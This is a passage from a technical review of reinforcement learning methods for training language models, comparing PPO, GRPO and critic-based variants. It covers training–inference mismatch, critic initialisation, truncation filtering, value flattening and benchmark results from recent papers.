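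PPO and GRPO instead apply each token's ratio to that token alone. Zheng and colleagues justify this as an approximation. If each ratio is 1 plus a small number, their product is roughly 1 plus the sum of those numbers. For 1,000 tokens with a ratio of 1.001 each, the approximation gives 2, while the true product is 2.7. With ratios of 1.01, it gives 11, while the true product is about 21,000. The approximation is therefore accurate only when both the engine mismatch and the staleness are small. Token-level ratios also leave another error, because they correct the choice of the next token given the text so far, but not how likely the current policy was to write that text.

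A single token's ratio can also cause problems. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the training and inference engines' probabilities for a mixture-of-experts model after reinforcement learning. Exact token-level correction raised their upper bound on the noise in the update to more than 20 times its uncorrected value. Most of the increase came from rare tokens on which the engines disagreed sharply.

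Practical methods accept some bias to limit this noise, for example by capping the ratios or ignoring tokens whose ratios fall outside a fixed range. *Deconstructing Off-Policy Ratios* (2026) lists more than a dozen papers that use variants of these ideas. Yu and colleagues use a cap of 1 + c(1 − p), where p is the token's probability in the training engine and c is a constant. With c = 1, the cap is 1.5 for a token with probability 0.5 and 1.01 for one with probability 0.99. They chose this form because a given difference in log-odds between the engines changes the ratio much more for an uncertain token than for a nearly certain one. Their method had the highest average score on five maths benchmarks for all three models they tested.

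Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* that PPO's clipping doesn't limit large ratios for tokens with negative advantages. Suppose the sampler gave a token a probability of 0.001 and the training engine gives it 0.9, so the ratio is 900. If the advantage is −1, PPO takes the smaller of −900 and the clipped value of −1.2, and the full ratio enters the update. This makes sense if the policy has really become much more likely to take a bad action, but it is harmful if the difference between the two probabilities is a numerical error.

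The same paper calculates the maximum gap between the usual training objective and the true improvement in reward. The classical bound grows with the square of the response length. For a response of 4,096 tokens, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies of at most 10⁻⁴ per token, the bound is 1,677, even though the reward can't exceed 1. Li, Liu and colleagues' tighter bounds reduce this to 8.2, which is still too large to guarantee anything. Typical errors may be different from these worst-case limits, but the limits show that the theory guarantees little for long responses. The paper proposes discarding a whole response if the two policies differ too much at any token.

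### Collapse with no value function

Mismatch between policies can make training collapse even without a value function. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) demonstrates this with REINFORCE, which needs no critic. With everything else held the same, the study compared a standard inference engine with VeXact, which was built to match the training engine's probabilities exactly.

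With the standard engine, a 30-billion-parameter model improved at first, but after 280 steps its average training reward fell from 0.57 to 0.26. Its score on a competition maths test fell from 0.29 to 0.07. With VeXact, the model kept improving and reached 0.75 in training and 0.53 on the test.

The engines disagreed only slightly on most tokens. In one sentence from a maths solution, the inference engine generated "The problem states that", while the training engine gave a higher probability to a colon and a new line after "states".

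In further experiments with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and GRPO, which has no critic, VeXact kept the training reward around 0.93. With two common ways of using the standard engine, the reward fell to about 0.4 in one case and eventually to almost zero in the other. Capping token ratios and also rejecting badly mismatched responses brought training close to the VeXact result. A collapse during PPO training therefore does not by itself show that the critic was at fault.

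Marek and Ryabinin explain how small differences between the sampler's probabilities and the training engine's can build up. If a model chooses between the words "so" and "thus" and the reward is 1 for either, the average update should be zero because neither word is better. But suppose the training engine gives "so" a probability of 0.5 and the sampler gives it 0.52. The gradient with respect to the log-odds of "so" is 0.5 when the sampler picks "so" and −0.5 when it picks "thus". The average update is then 0.52 × 0.5 − 0.48 × 0.5 = 0.02 in favour of "so".

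If the sampler's probability stayed at 0.52, the push would stop once the training engine's probability reached 0.52. But developers regularly copy the new weights into the sampler. If the sampler's numerical error again makes "so" slightly more likely than it is in the training engine, the push continues. As in the two-state example, the target moves ahead as training approaches it. Marek and Ryabinin call this effect drift.

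In their analysis, the average update at any point in the text is

E[R · ∇ log p] = E[R] · E[∇ log p] + Cov(R, ∇ log p)

where the averages are over the sampler's choices, and R is the reward after subtracting any baseline. The covariance term reflects which tokens lead to higher reward. The first term on the right is drift, which is zero when the two engines agree.

GRPO's group baseline reduces drift but doesn't remove it. In the running maths example, the average reward after the substitution is 0.9. Subtracting the baseline of 0.5 leaves 0.4, so about 44% of the drift at that point remains. A baseline equal to the exact value, 0.9, would cancel it. An accurate critic could therefore help, although Marek and Ryabinin's solution doesn't need one. Their method, score centering, subtracts the average gradient under the sampler's probabilities.

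Score centering was tested on a 30-billion-parameter model by lowering the precision of the sampler. With a moderate reduction, even uncorrected training was stable and reached 58% accuracy on the training problems. With a more severe reduction, uncorrected training collapsed within 200 steps, while score centering reached 52% and capped importance ratios reached 51%. With the most severe reduction, score centering reached 30%, capped ratios reached 12%, and every other method stayed below 5%.

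Staleness and numerical mismatch also needed different remedies. In tests with a smaller model, PPO's clipping kept training stable when the sampler received new weights only every 64 steps, but not when the sampler used low-precision arithmetic. Marek and Ryabinin made these mismatches severe so that training would fail in short runs. They expect milder mismatch to cause the same problem more slowly, but did not test this in long runs.

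Clipping the importance ratio may matter more for stability than using it as a correction. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO on arithmetic puzzles, using two updates per batch. Removing only the correction made little difference, but removing only the clipping made training unstable. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports a similar result for GSPO, whose learning curves mostly overlapped whether or not the ratios were used as weights.

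Zhang, Kim and colleagues also found that GRPO collapsed with only one update per batch, which should be the safest case. The current and old policies are then identical, so every ratio is 1 and clipping never applies. But the researchers computed both probabilities in each ratio with the training engine, so the ratios couldn't reflect a mismatch with the inference engine.

Zheng and colleagues, of Alibaba's Qwen team, found that training was most stable with one update per batch and importance ratios that also corrected for the mismatch between the training and inference engines. With several updates per batch, they needed both clipping and routing replay. The difference in correction may explain why their results differ from those of Zhang, Kim and colleagues, but the models and tasks also differed. The Qwen team used no critics because it found reliable ones very hard to build at scale,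 but it still needed these measures to keep training stable.

Mismatch may also be partly a symptom of unstable training. *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that the mismatch grows with gradient noise and with changes in the model during training, so better numerical precision addresses only part of the problem. Its method lowers the learning rate when the average response length surges, which the paper identifies as an early sign of instability. This stabilised training and reduced the mismatch between the engines without changing how either one calculates probabilities.

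## How a faulty critic destabilises training

The critic can also cause training to collapse, even when the current policy has just generated all the text. The critic may start with wrong predictions, or it may learn accurately from a misleading set of responses.

### A critic that starts as a reward model

In RLHF, developers often initialise the critic with the reward model's weights, because the reward model already reads a response and outputs a number. Yuan and colleagues, of ByteDance, found that this makes PPO fail on problems that need long reasoning. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition maths, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and used λ = 0.95 for both the critic and the policy. As soon as training started, responses became much shorter and test scores fell.

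The program that scored the answers ignored the reasoning, so length couldn't affect the reward directly. Yuan and colleagues instead trace the change to the critic:

1. A reward model learns to score only finished responses. It tends to give unfinished ones low scores, and the scores are lowest near the beginning.
2. A critic copied from it therefore predicts low values early in a response and higher values later, even if the probability of success hasn't changed.
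3. Each rise in the prediction is a positive TD error. Generalized advantage estimation adds these errors up, which gives early tokens large positive advantages.
4. The policy comes to favour those tokens, and its responses shrink.

If the critic's prediction rises by 0.01 per token for no good reason, a token far from the end gets a false advantage of about 0.01 / (1 − 0.95) = 0.2.

A bonus shared by every token the policy could have chosen cancels out on average, so responses shrink only if the critic's error favours stopping over continuing. For example, suppose a correct answer receives a reward of 1 and a wrong answer receives 0. The model can either answer at once, which succeeds 40% of the time, or reason for several thousand more tokens, which succeeds 60% of the time. If it answers at once, the real reward arrives within a few tokens, so the estimated return averages about 0.4. If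 it continues, the estimate depends almost entirely on the critic's predictions for the next few dozen tokens. If the critic predicts 0.3 for such unfinished text, PPO will favour answering at once, although the expected reward for reasoning is 0.2 higher.

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, explain changes in length differently. They study PPO with the loss averaged over each response's tokens. With λ below 1, the final reward directly affects only the tokens near the end, and their share of the average falls as the response grows. The loss is therefore lower when a penalised response is longer or a rewarded one is shorter. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four problems that it never solved, so every reward was −0.5. Its responses grew longer as the loss fell.

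By itself, this dilution effect should lengthen responses to problems that the model mostly fails. But the derivation assumes that the critic's predictions barely change from one token to the next, and a critic copied from a reward model breaks that assumption. For a 1,000-token response whose final reward is 1 below the last prediction, a steady rise in the predictions of more than 0.001 per token outweighs the dilution effect.

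### Pretraining the critic and separating the two λs

Yuan and colleagues made two repairs and called the result Value-Calibrated PPO (VC-PPO). The first is to pretrain the critic before training the policy. They freeze the policy, let it generate responses, and train the critic on the actual final rewards. The critic's error fell quickly at first, as its predictions moved into the right range, and then more slowly. They interpret the slow stage as the critic learning which tokens help. Pretraining for 100 steps worked best. After 100 steps of policy training, the model scored 30.1% on AIME, compared with 20.6% for 50 steps of pretraining and 25.1% for 150. They suspect the longest pretraining overfitted.

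The other fix is to set λ separately for the two networks, at 1 for the critic's targets and below 1 for the policy's advantages.

The paper reports that these repairs raised PPO's AIME score from 5.6% to 49.0%. However, the lower score comes from a run with an 8,000-token context and the higher one from a run with 16,000. With 8,000 tokens for both, the rise is from 5.6% to 41.9%:

| Method | λ for the critic | λ for the policy | AIME score |
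|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 0.95 | 0.95 | 5.6% |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 0.9 | 34.3% |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 0.95 | 41.3% |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 0.99 | 41.9% |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 1 | 29.4% |
| GRPO | – | – | 35.8% |

With 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO led GRPO by 48.8% to 38.9% on AIME, but the two were nearly equal on science questions and competitive programming.

The ablations, which remove one repair at a time, are incomplete. The paper's score of 29.4% for VC-PPO without separate λs matches the score of the run that used λ = 1 for both networks. The scores on science questions match too, so the two results probably come from the same run. If so, the ablations don't show what happens when a pretrained critic keeps learning from targets with λ = 0.95. The paper's tables also have no run that omits only the pretraining.

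*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same company, fills the second gap. The method combines both repairs with five other changes, including a token-level loss and several attempts at each prompt. It scored 60 on AIME 2024, compared with 5 for ordinary PPO and 50 for DAPO, which has no critic. Three repeated runs peaked at 60 to 61. Without critic pretraining, the score was 11, and training collapsed as it did with ordinary PPO. Without separate λs, the score was 33. Removing any one of the other changes lowered the score by 5 to 15 points.

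The drops in score from removing each of the seven changes add up to 123 points, but the whole method gained only 55 over ordinary PPO. The changes therefore depend on one another, and an ablation can't show how much of the gain each one contributed.

VAPO also introduced a rule that sets the policy's λ from the response length H, λ = 1 − 1/(αH), with α = 0.05. In a 10,000-token response, this gives the final reward a direct weight of about two billionths in the first token's advantage. Advantages for early tokens therefore still depend almost entirely on the critic's predictions, but the critic has now learned from real rewards.

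### Can any value function be used without bias?

The critic's current prediction acts as a baseline, so it adds no bias to the policy update, but its later predictions can. Yuan and colleagues' claim that any value function can be used without adding bias therefore holds only for the current prediction. Schulman and colleagues state the general condition that, apart from the baseline, the estimate must have the right average for every action.

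In the example of answering or continuing, lowering the prediction at the moment of choice from 0.5 to 0.1 raises both advantages by 0.4 without changing the gap between them. But lowering the predictions that follow the choice to continue, from 0.6 to 0.3, reverses the preference. The claim is true in the narrower sense that, if the critic is accurate, it doesn't matter which λ produced it. VC-PPO's better scores with λ below 1 suggest that reducing noise helped more than the added bias hurt.

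*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoided this bias by using λ = 1 for both networks. Its critic started from an ordinary pretrained language model with a random output layer, rather than from a reward model. Training was stable for models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and responses grew longer as scores rose. With λ = 0.95, the reward rose slowly and fluctuated, and response length became unstable. PPO can therefore train stably on long reasoning without VC-PPO's separate λs.

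Researchers still disagree on the best λ for the policy. Hu and colleagues found that 1 worked best, whereas Yuan and colleagues got much better results just below 1, and Fatemi and colleagues report that λ = 1 made training slower or unstable. Hu and colleagues averaged each policy update over 8,192 responses, which would help with λ = 1, where the estimate is noisy but unbiased. The studies also used different data and different starting points for the critic, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of λ.

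### Critics that classify instead of regress

A critic can also be inaccurate because of how it learns. PPO usually trains it to minimise the squared difference between its prediction and the target. *Start Classifying* (2026) keeps the policy update the same but replaces this loss with HL-Gauss, which treats value prediction as a classification problem. It divides the range of possible values into 101 bins, and the critic assigns a probability to each. The training target is a narrow bell curve around the observed return, so bins near the return also get some weight. The critic's value estimate is the average of the bin values, weighted by their probabilities.

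On five maths competitions, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 15.9% to 18.7%. The share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 38.5% to 48.1%. Ordinary PPO had lowered that share slightly, from 40.7% before training to 38.5%.

Classification alone doesn't explain the gain. A critic with only two bins, for success and failure, gave an average score of 15.5%, and one with many bins but no smoothing gave 14.9%. Splitting each target between the two nearest bins gave 17.6%.

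The squared-error critic overestimated the chance of success for attempts that were likely to fail. If the true probability of success is 0.3 but the critic predicts 0.6, then with λ = 1 a failure gets an advantage of −0.6 instead of −0.3, and a success gets +0.4 instead of +0.7. This error only changes the baseline, so the average update is still correct, but individual updates penalise failures too heavily and reward rare successes too little.

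On AIME problems from 2024, the average advantage with the squared-error critic was −0.60 for failures and +0.23 for successes. With HL-Gauss, the averages were about −0.46 and +0.46. Equal sizes don't prove that a critic is accurate, because an exact critic produces them only when half of the responses succeed. *Start Classifying* provides better evidence by comparing the critic's predictions with success rates estimated from 256 sampled continuations at each of thousands of points. HL-Gauss reduced the critic's calibration error by 18%. The tests covered only Qwen models with 4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

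A critic that is better calibrated on average may still not change its prediction at a decisive step. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) found that critics' predictions often barely change where the measured value changes sharply.

### Dropping truncated responses

Training systems cut off responses that reach a length limit. A truncated maths solution usually gets no reward because it has no final answer, even if its reasoning was sound. Some developers therefore leave truncated responses out of the policy update, a practice known as overlong filtering. *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) shows that leaving these responses out of the critic's training as well causes problems.

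Their derivation takes one prompt and treats each response y as a single action. Let c be the probability that the policy finishes a response within the limit, and let m be the average reward of finished responses. Then

m = (1/c) Σ π(y) R(y), summed over finished y

Differentiating with respect to the policy's weights gives

∇m = E[ R ∇ log π | finished ] − m ∇ log c

Since c is the sum of π(y) over finished responses, ∇ log c equals the average of ∇ log π over those responses. Substituting this gives

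∇m = E[ (R − m) ∇ log π | finished ]

A critic trained only on finished responses learns to predict m. The right-hand side then equals the filtered policy update, which uses only finished responses and gives each an advantage of R − m. Training therefore raises the average reward of finished responses but gives the policy no direct incentive to finish.

Suppose unfinished responses get zero, and compare two policies:

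| Policy | Finishes | Average reward when finished | Overall average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% of the time | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| B | 20% of the time | 0.8 | 0.16 |

Policy A earns almost three times as much total reward as policy B, but policy B scores higher on the filtered objective. A more accurate critic makes this worse, because the policy then follows the wrong objective more closely.

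A baseline normally leaves the expected update unchanged because ∇ log π averages to zero over all responses. Over finished responses alone, it averages to ∇ log c, where c is the probability of finishing, and this is the direction that makes finishing more likely. If m is the mean reward of finished responses, the filtered update without a baseline is ∇m + m∇ log c, which points in the same direction as the gradient of the overall reward, cm. Subtracting m as a baseline removes the second term, which makes finishing more likely.

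To fix this, Zhou and colleagues filter only the policy update and train the critic on every response. The critic then predicts cm, and the update becomes ∇m + (1 − c)m∇ log c. This restores 80% of the pressure to finish for policy B but only 10% for policy A, so the correction is strongest when truncation is common.

The derivation assumes an accurate critic, ignores PPO's clipping, and doesn't carry over exactly to token-by-token advantages, where the critic compares each token with the finished continuations from that point. The experiments nonetheless followed the predicted pattern. Zhou and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on open-ended coding problems with continuous scores and a limit of 32,768 tokens. When they filtered both the policy and the critic, the reward of finished responses rose, but eventually almost all responses exceeded the limit. Without filtering,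 the reward collapsed repeatedly. Filtering only the policy worked best, although truncation spiked near step 160.

The same failure can occur without a critic. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a GRPO-style run that left truncated responses out of both the group average and the update. Accuracy on finished responses rose, but more responses were truncated and overall accuracy fell. The report calls this a form of reward hacking, since the policy improved the quantity it was optimising at the expense of the real goal. The Skywork team got better results by keeping the penalty for truncation, which shortened responses without reducing accuracy at a 32,000-token limit.

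### Prompts with noisy rewards

Keeping truncated responses in the critic's training makes its targets noisier, and some prompts are much noisier than others. Let μ be the average return for a prompt and σ its standard deviation. For the weights of the critic's output layer, Zhou and colleagues show that the average squared size of the gradient is proportional to

(V̂ − μ)² + σ²

The critic's expected squared error on a prompt is the sum of two terms: the square of its real error, which shrinks as it learns, and the variance of the rewards (σ²), which remains even when the critic is perfect. Suppose the critic is wrong by 0.05 on two prompts, one with σ = 0.05 and the other with σ = 0.4. The sums are 0.005 and 0.1625, so the noisier prompt produces a squared gradient about 32 times as large, although the critic is equally wrong on both.

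These noisy gradients would cancel out over enough data, but a few prompts may dominate a finite batch. In measurements of 512 coding responses at each of three points in training, noisier prompts tended to produce larger gradients, and the pattern grew stronger as training went on.

EasyPPO divides each prompt's critic loss by the standard deviation of its sampled rewards. This changes how strongly each prompt affects the shared parameters, but not the best prediction for any prompt. A lower limit on the standard deviation keeps prompts with identical rewards from receiving enormous loss weights.

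EasyPPO also splits each batch into four smaller ones for the critic, so that one extreme response affects fewer others. PPO systems commonly scale down a gradient that exceeds a fixed size, which means one extreme response can shrink the influence of the other 511 in a batch of 512, but only 127 others in a batch of 128. Smaller batches average out less noise, so this change depends on the reweighting. On the coding task, training without reweighting recovered from a drop when the critic used one large batch, but collapsed permanently when it used four small ones. With reweighting, training was stable in both cases.

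### Results on three tasks

Zhou and colleagues compared EasyPPO with four other versions of PPO on coding, competition maths and question answering with a search tool. These are each method's best validation scores, out of 100:

| Method | Coding | AIME 2024 | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.9 | 64.1 | 39.5 |
| PPO, filtering only the policy update | 13.9 | 60.7 | 41.7 |
| PPO with HL-Gauss | 10.4 | 63.1 | 42.3 |
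| VAPO | 5.6 | 54.9 | 40.4 |
| EasyPPO | 14.8 | 65.5 | 43.2 |

EasyPPO scored 0.9 to 1.5 points higher than the next best method, but its larger advantage was stability. Every other method collapsed on at least one task, and three of them fell to almost zero on all seven test sets for the search task.

The main comparison has only one run per method and task. On coding, the researchers also ran EasyPPO and policy-only filtering three times each. EasyPPO never collapsed, while policy-only filtering collapsed twice. This is encouraging but weak evidence on its own, because if the methods were equally prone to collapse and two of the six runs collapsed, both would be policy-only filtering runs one time in five.

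VAPO beat ordinary PPO by 55 points in its own paper but scored low in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, possibly in part because the two papers mean different things by ordinary PPO. Yue and colleagues' version used λ = 0.95 and a critic copied from a reward model. Zhou and colleagues' version used λ = 1 and trained the critic for 30 steps before changing the policy, so it already avoided the failures that VC-PPO was designed to fix. Zhou and colleagues also used a newer model and left out VAPO's extra training on correct answers.

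The measurements also show that a critic can fit the returns well even when training has failed. On the coding task, the HL-Gauss critic explained almost all the variation in returns only after the policy trained with it had collapsed.

### Collapse without bootstrapping

Classical divergence requires both bootstrapping and off-policy data. In Zhou and colleagues' runs, ordinary PPO collapsed even though the latest weights generated every batch and both networks were trained with λ = 1. Small numerical differences between the inference and training engines may have contributed. But the repeated runs suggest that the critic matters too, because EasyPPO and policy-only filtering differ only in how they train it.

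The collapse that Yuan and colleagues studied involved bootstrapping, since the policy and the critic both used λ = 0.95. But it began with the first policy updates, when the critic's predictions were already wrong because of its initialisation. VAPO without pretraining is a cleaner test because its critic learned only from final rewards. Training still collapsed, although the policy's advantages relied on the critic's predictions for later tokens. A target network, a common safeguard against divergence, wouldn't have helped that critic learn, because its targets never contained its own predictions.

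## Critics that predict the outcome but miss the decisive step

A critic can train stably and predict final outcomes well, yet provide almost no information about which step mattered. In the three-step maths example, the critic's prediction should rise from 0.5 to 0.9 when the substitution appears. If it doesn't rise, the critic assigns credit no better than GRPO does.

### Comparing predictions with real continuations

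Kazemnejad and colleagues measured what PPO's critic should have predicted. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition maths with λ = 1, the best setting in their search. At each step of sampled solutions, they sampled 256 continuations from the policy and used the share that were correct as the reference value, which has a standard error of at most 0.03.

The critic's explained variance against reference values, the usual measure of how well a critic is trained, was high, between 0.7 and 0.9 across tasks. But few of its predictions were within 0.05 of the reference at first, and the share rose only to 65% over training. The critic gave high values to some points from which the policy almost always failed, and low values to some from which the policy almost always succeeded.

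They also sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave its highest prediction to the best one. For most of training, it did so about 20% of the time, the rate expected from random choice. Most steps barely change the probability of success, so some of these choices must have been near-ties. But near-ties can't explain the whole result, because averaging the outcomes of a few fresh continuations identified the best step far more reliably.

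The critic's error also grew as the solution progressed, although outcomes become more certain and should be easier to predict towards the end. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the critic partly memorises the early steps, which resemble its training data, and generalises poorly to the more varied later ones.

Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, repeated the ranking test with a newer 8-billion-parameter model. An ordinary critic did better than chance, but not by much. They also tested a critic that writes out its reasoning before giving a score:

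| Candidate steps | Random choice | Ordinary critic | Critic that reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 71% |
| 4 | 25% | 39% | 49% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20% | 33% |

An ordinary critic mostly learns how difficult the problem is. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Hista and Numca*, froze a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and trained a critic on its responses. They compared the critic's predictions with success rates over 20 continuations from each of about 5,000 points in solutions to 1,000 maths problems. With λ = 1, the critic's average absolute error on unseen data was 0.161. Using the average reward of 40 responses to the same problem as the prediction at every point gave an error of 0.164. Part of both errors comes from sampling noise in the measured success rates, since with 20 continuations even a perfect critic would have an average error of up to 0.09.

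### What explained variance leaves out

Explained variance can be high when a critic knows only how hard each problem is. Suppose half of the problems are easy and half are hard, and each solution contains one decisive choice. Good and poor choices are equally common, and the true probabilities of success after the choice are these:

| Problem | After a good choice | After a poor choice | Critic's prediction after either |
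|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Hard | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The four true values have a variance of 0.1. The critic is wrong by 0.1 every time, so its mean squared error is 0.01 and its explained variance is 1 − 0.01/0.1 = 0.9. Its explained variance is high because differences between problems account for 0.09 of the variance, and the critic gets those right, but its predictions don't distinguish a good choice from a poor one.

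Reference values take a lot of compute to estimate, so developers usually calculate explained variance from the final rewards instead. In this example, the rewards have a variance of 0.25, most of which comes from chance after the decisive choice. The critic in the table would score 0.36 and an exact critic only 0.4, so the measure barely distinguishes a critic that misses the decisive choice from an exact one.

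Explained variance also depends on the mix of problems. In *S3AC*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model with a critic in two ways, either with one response per problem or with groups of responses, discarding groups that all succeeded or all failed. Late in training, explained variance was 0.67 with single responses and 0.37 with groups, but the two models had nearly equal benchmark averages, 80.9 and 80.5. Filtering removes many of the easiest and hardest problems, whose outcomes are the easiest to predict, so the lower score needn't mean a worse critic.

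One remedy is to calculate explained variance separately for each problem, as *EVPO* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does. By this measure, the critic in the table scores zero. *EVPO* proves that a critic with a positive score makes advantages less noisy than the group's average reward would, while one with a negative score makes them noisier. Its method therefore uses the critic only when the score is positive, and the group average otherwise. On a small validation set of 32 competition maths problems, with 16 attempts each, it reached 41.6%, compared with 37.3% for PPO and 37.9% for GRPO. But a positive score doesn't show that the critic recognises decisive steps, because a critic could get one by recognising failed solutions only near the end, long after the mistake.

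### Flat predictions

*Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* uses the term Value Flattening for critic predictions that vary too little within a response. The study trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths with λ = 1. It then estimated the true value at 19 evenly spaced points in each of 64 responses, using 128 to 256 continuations per point. The success rate of these continuations often changed sharply between neighbouring points, while the critic's prediction barely changed and sometimes moved in the wrong direction.

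During training, the critic's average prediction for a response became better at separating correct responses from wrong ones, but a shrinking share of the variation in its predictions came from differences within responses.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar pattern in two sample solutions. The critic's value didn't fall at the step that contained the underlying error. It rose when the model verified a conclusion, but not at the earlier steps that led to it. The paper attributes this to the critic predicting the success of the whole solution, not the correctness of the current step. That is a good reason not to use its value to measure confidence in individual claims, but it doesn't fully explain the timing. An exact value function would fall at the error itself unless the model was going to recover anyway. The paper's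 observations alone don't show whether the critic missed a harmful error or the model would have recovered from it.

*Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* also tested a setting where the true values are known. In FrozenLake, an agent crosses a grid from a start to a goal while avoiding holes, and its moves have partly random results. The value of each cell is the probability of reaching the goal from there. As the grid grew and the training settings stayed fixed, the critic's predictions became smoother across cells and less accurate. This flattening therefore also occurs outside language models. But a larger grid has more values to learn, so the test can't separate the effect of size from that of too little training.

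### The same label at every token

Training the critic with λ = 1 avoids the instability of bootstrapping, but every token in a response then gets the same noisy label, the final reward R. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* argues that repeating the label pushes the critic towards predicting nearly the same value at every token.

Let vₜ be the prediction at position t of a response with T positions, and let v̄ be the average prediction. Each error can be written as

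vₜ − R = (vₜ − v̄) + (v̄ − R)

Squaring this and averaging over positions produces a cross-term, 2(v̄ − R) times the average of vₜ − v̄. That average is zero, because deviations from a mean cancel out. What remains is

(1/T) Σₜ (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σₜ (vₜ − v̄)²

The first term on the right is the error of the average prediction. The second, which the study calls an implicit variance penalty, is the variance of the predictions within the response. It is zero when those predictions are all the same.

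In the maths example, the exact values before the three steps of the correct solution are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, with an average of 0.63. Their mean squared error against the reward of 1 is 0.17, of which 0.134 comes from the gap between the average and the reward, and 0.036 from the variance of the values. Predicting 0.63 at every step would give an error of only 0.134, so on this one response, a critic that correctly recognises the substitution has a higher error than one that misses it and predicts the average throughout.

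Despite the penalty, the expected squared error is still smallest when each prediction equals the true value, because the noise in the rewards adds the same amount to the error whatever the critic predicts. Across all solutions in the example, including those that use another method, exact values give an average error of 0.197, while predicting 0.5 everywhere gives 0.25. The critic can't predict 0.63 from the start for only the solutions that will later contain the substitution, because all solutions start with the same text. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, the critic would therefore learn the true values.

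In a single successful response, the labels before and after the decisive substitution are both 1, so they don't show that it helped. The evidence comes from comparing responses, since 90% of those with the substitution succeed and only 10% of those without it do. To use this evidence, the critic has to recognise the same idea in different words. A response of 5,000 tokens supplies 5,000 labels but only one independent outcome.

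The critic uses the same weights at every token, which makes it harder to single out the decisive step. Consecutive prefixes of a response differ by one token, and *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* found that they produce similar internal representations and gradients. The similarity declined with the distance between tokens. When thousands of similar updates all use the same label, they mostly move the predictions for the whole response together.

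Bootstrapped targets can differ from one token to the next, but they don't correct flattening by themselves, because a flat critic already matches nearly all of its one-step targets. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, lowering λ from 1 to 0.95 slightly increased the critic's error, from 0.161 to 0.169.

### Training on three positions

As a remedy, *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* proposes training the critic at only a few widely separated positions. Its method, SP3O (sparse proximal policy optimization), applies the critic's loss 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each response. Responses of at least 6,144 tokens get a fourth position at 95%. The critic still predicts a value at every token, and the policy update stays the same.

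SP3O reduced the critic's squared error by 36%, 11% and 21% at the 30%, 60% and 90% points of the response, compared with ordinary PPO. SP3O trains the critic at those same points, so the figures don't show how much the critic's predictions improved in between. In six example problems, the predictions also followed the measured values more closely over the whole response.

The policies improved as well. These are average scores over seven maths benchmarks and six general reasoning benchmarks:

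| Model and benchmarks | PPO | GRPO | SP3O |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, maths | 37.6 | 39.3 | 45.6 |
| 8 billion parameters, maths | 48.5 | 47.9 | 50.5 |
| 4 billion parameters, general | 52.0 | 56.4 | 59.3 |
| 8 billion parameters, general | 64.4 | 64.9 | 66.4 |

On maths, SP3O beat PPO by 8 points with the smaller model but only 2 with the larger one. PPO was also an unusually weak baseline with the smaller model, scoring below GRPO on both sets of benchmarks.

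Ablations support using few positions but leave the reason uncertain. Training rewards were highest with three positions, stayed fairly high up to eight, and fell close to the level of ordinary PPO with 16 or 64. But reducing the number of positions is not enough, because three randomly placed positions gave a maths score of 36.6, slightly below ordinary PPO.

The study suggests that random positions can fall close together and produce redundant updates, but this is unlikely to be the main reason, because the smallest gap between three random positions averages one eighth of the response, or 500 tokens in a response of 4,000. Poor coverage of the ending may matter more, since about half the time none of the three falls in the last fifth. In another ablation, adding the position at 95% raised the maths score from 44.1 to 45.6 and cut the rate of repetitive output from 18.3% to 1.1%.

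*Knowing When to Ask* (2026) trains models to decide when to use tools. Like *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, it trains its critic at only a few positions, in this case the boundaries between segments of a response. It uses the final reward as the target at each boundary because the final reward is unbiased and, when it is either 0 or 1, has limited variance.

### More computation or broader data

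Shan and colleagues offer a different explanation for poor critics, which is that an ordinary critic must make its prediction in a single pass through the network. One pass allows only a fixed number of sequential calculations, and judging whether a half-finished solution will succeed may require working through part of the problem. Their formal argument concerns worst cases and relies on a widely believed but unproved conjecture in complexity theory, so they also tested the explanation experimentally. They froze the policy and trained critics with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, ten times at each size. The error was about the same at every size and varied sharply between runs.

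The reasoning critic writes out its reasoning and then scores the chance of success from 0 to 10. Its error was lower than the ordinary critic's at every model size and fell as the model grew. Training a policy with it gave an average maths score of 51.9, compared with 50.4 for VC-PPO and 50.2 for GRPO, but each iteration took about 2.1 times as much computation as ordinary PPO. The reasoning critic also makes one prediction per segment, whereas the ordinary critic was trained on every token, so part of the improvement could come from sparser supervision.

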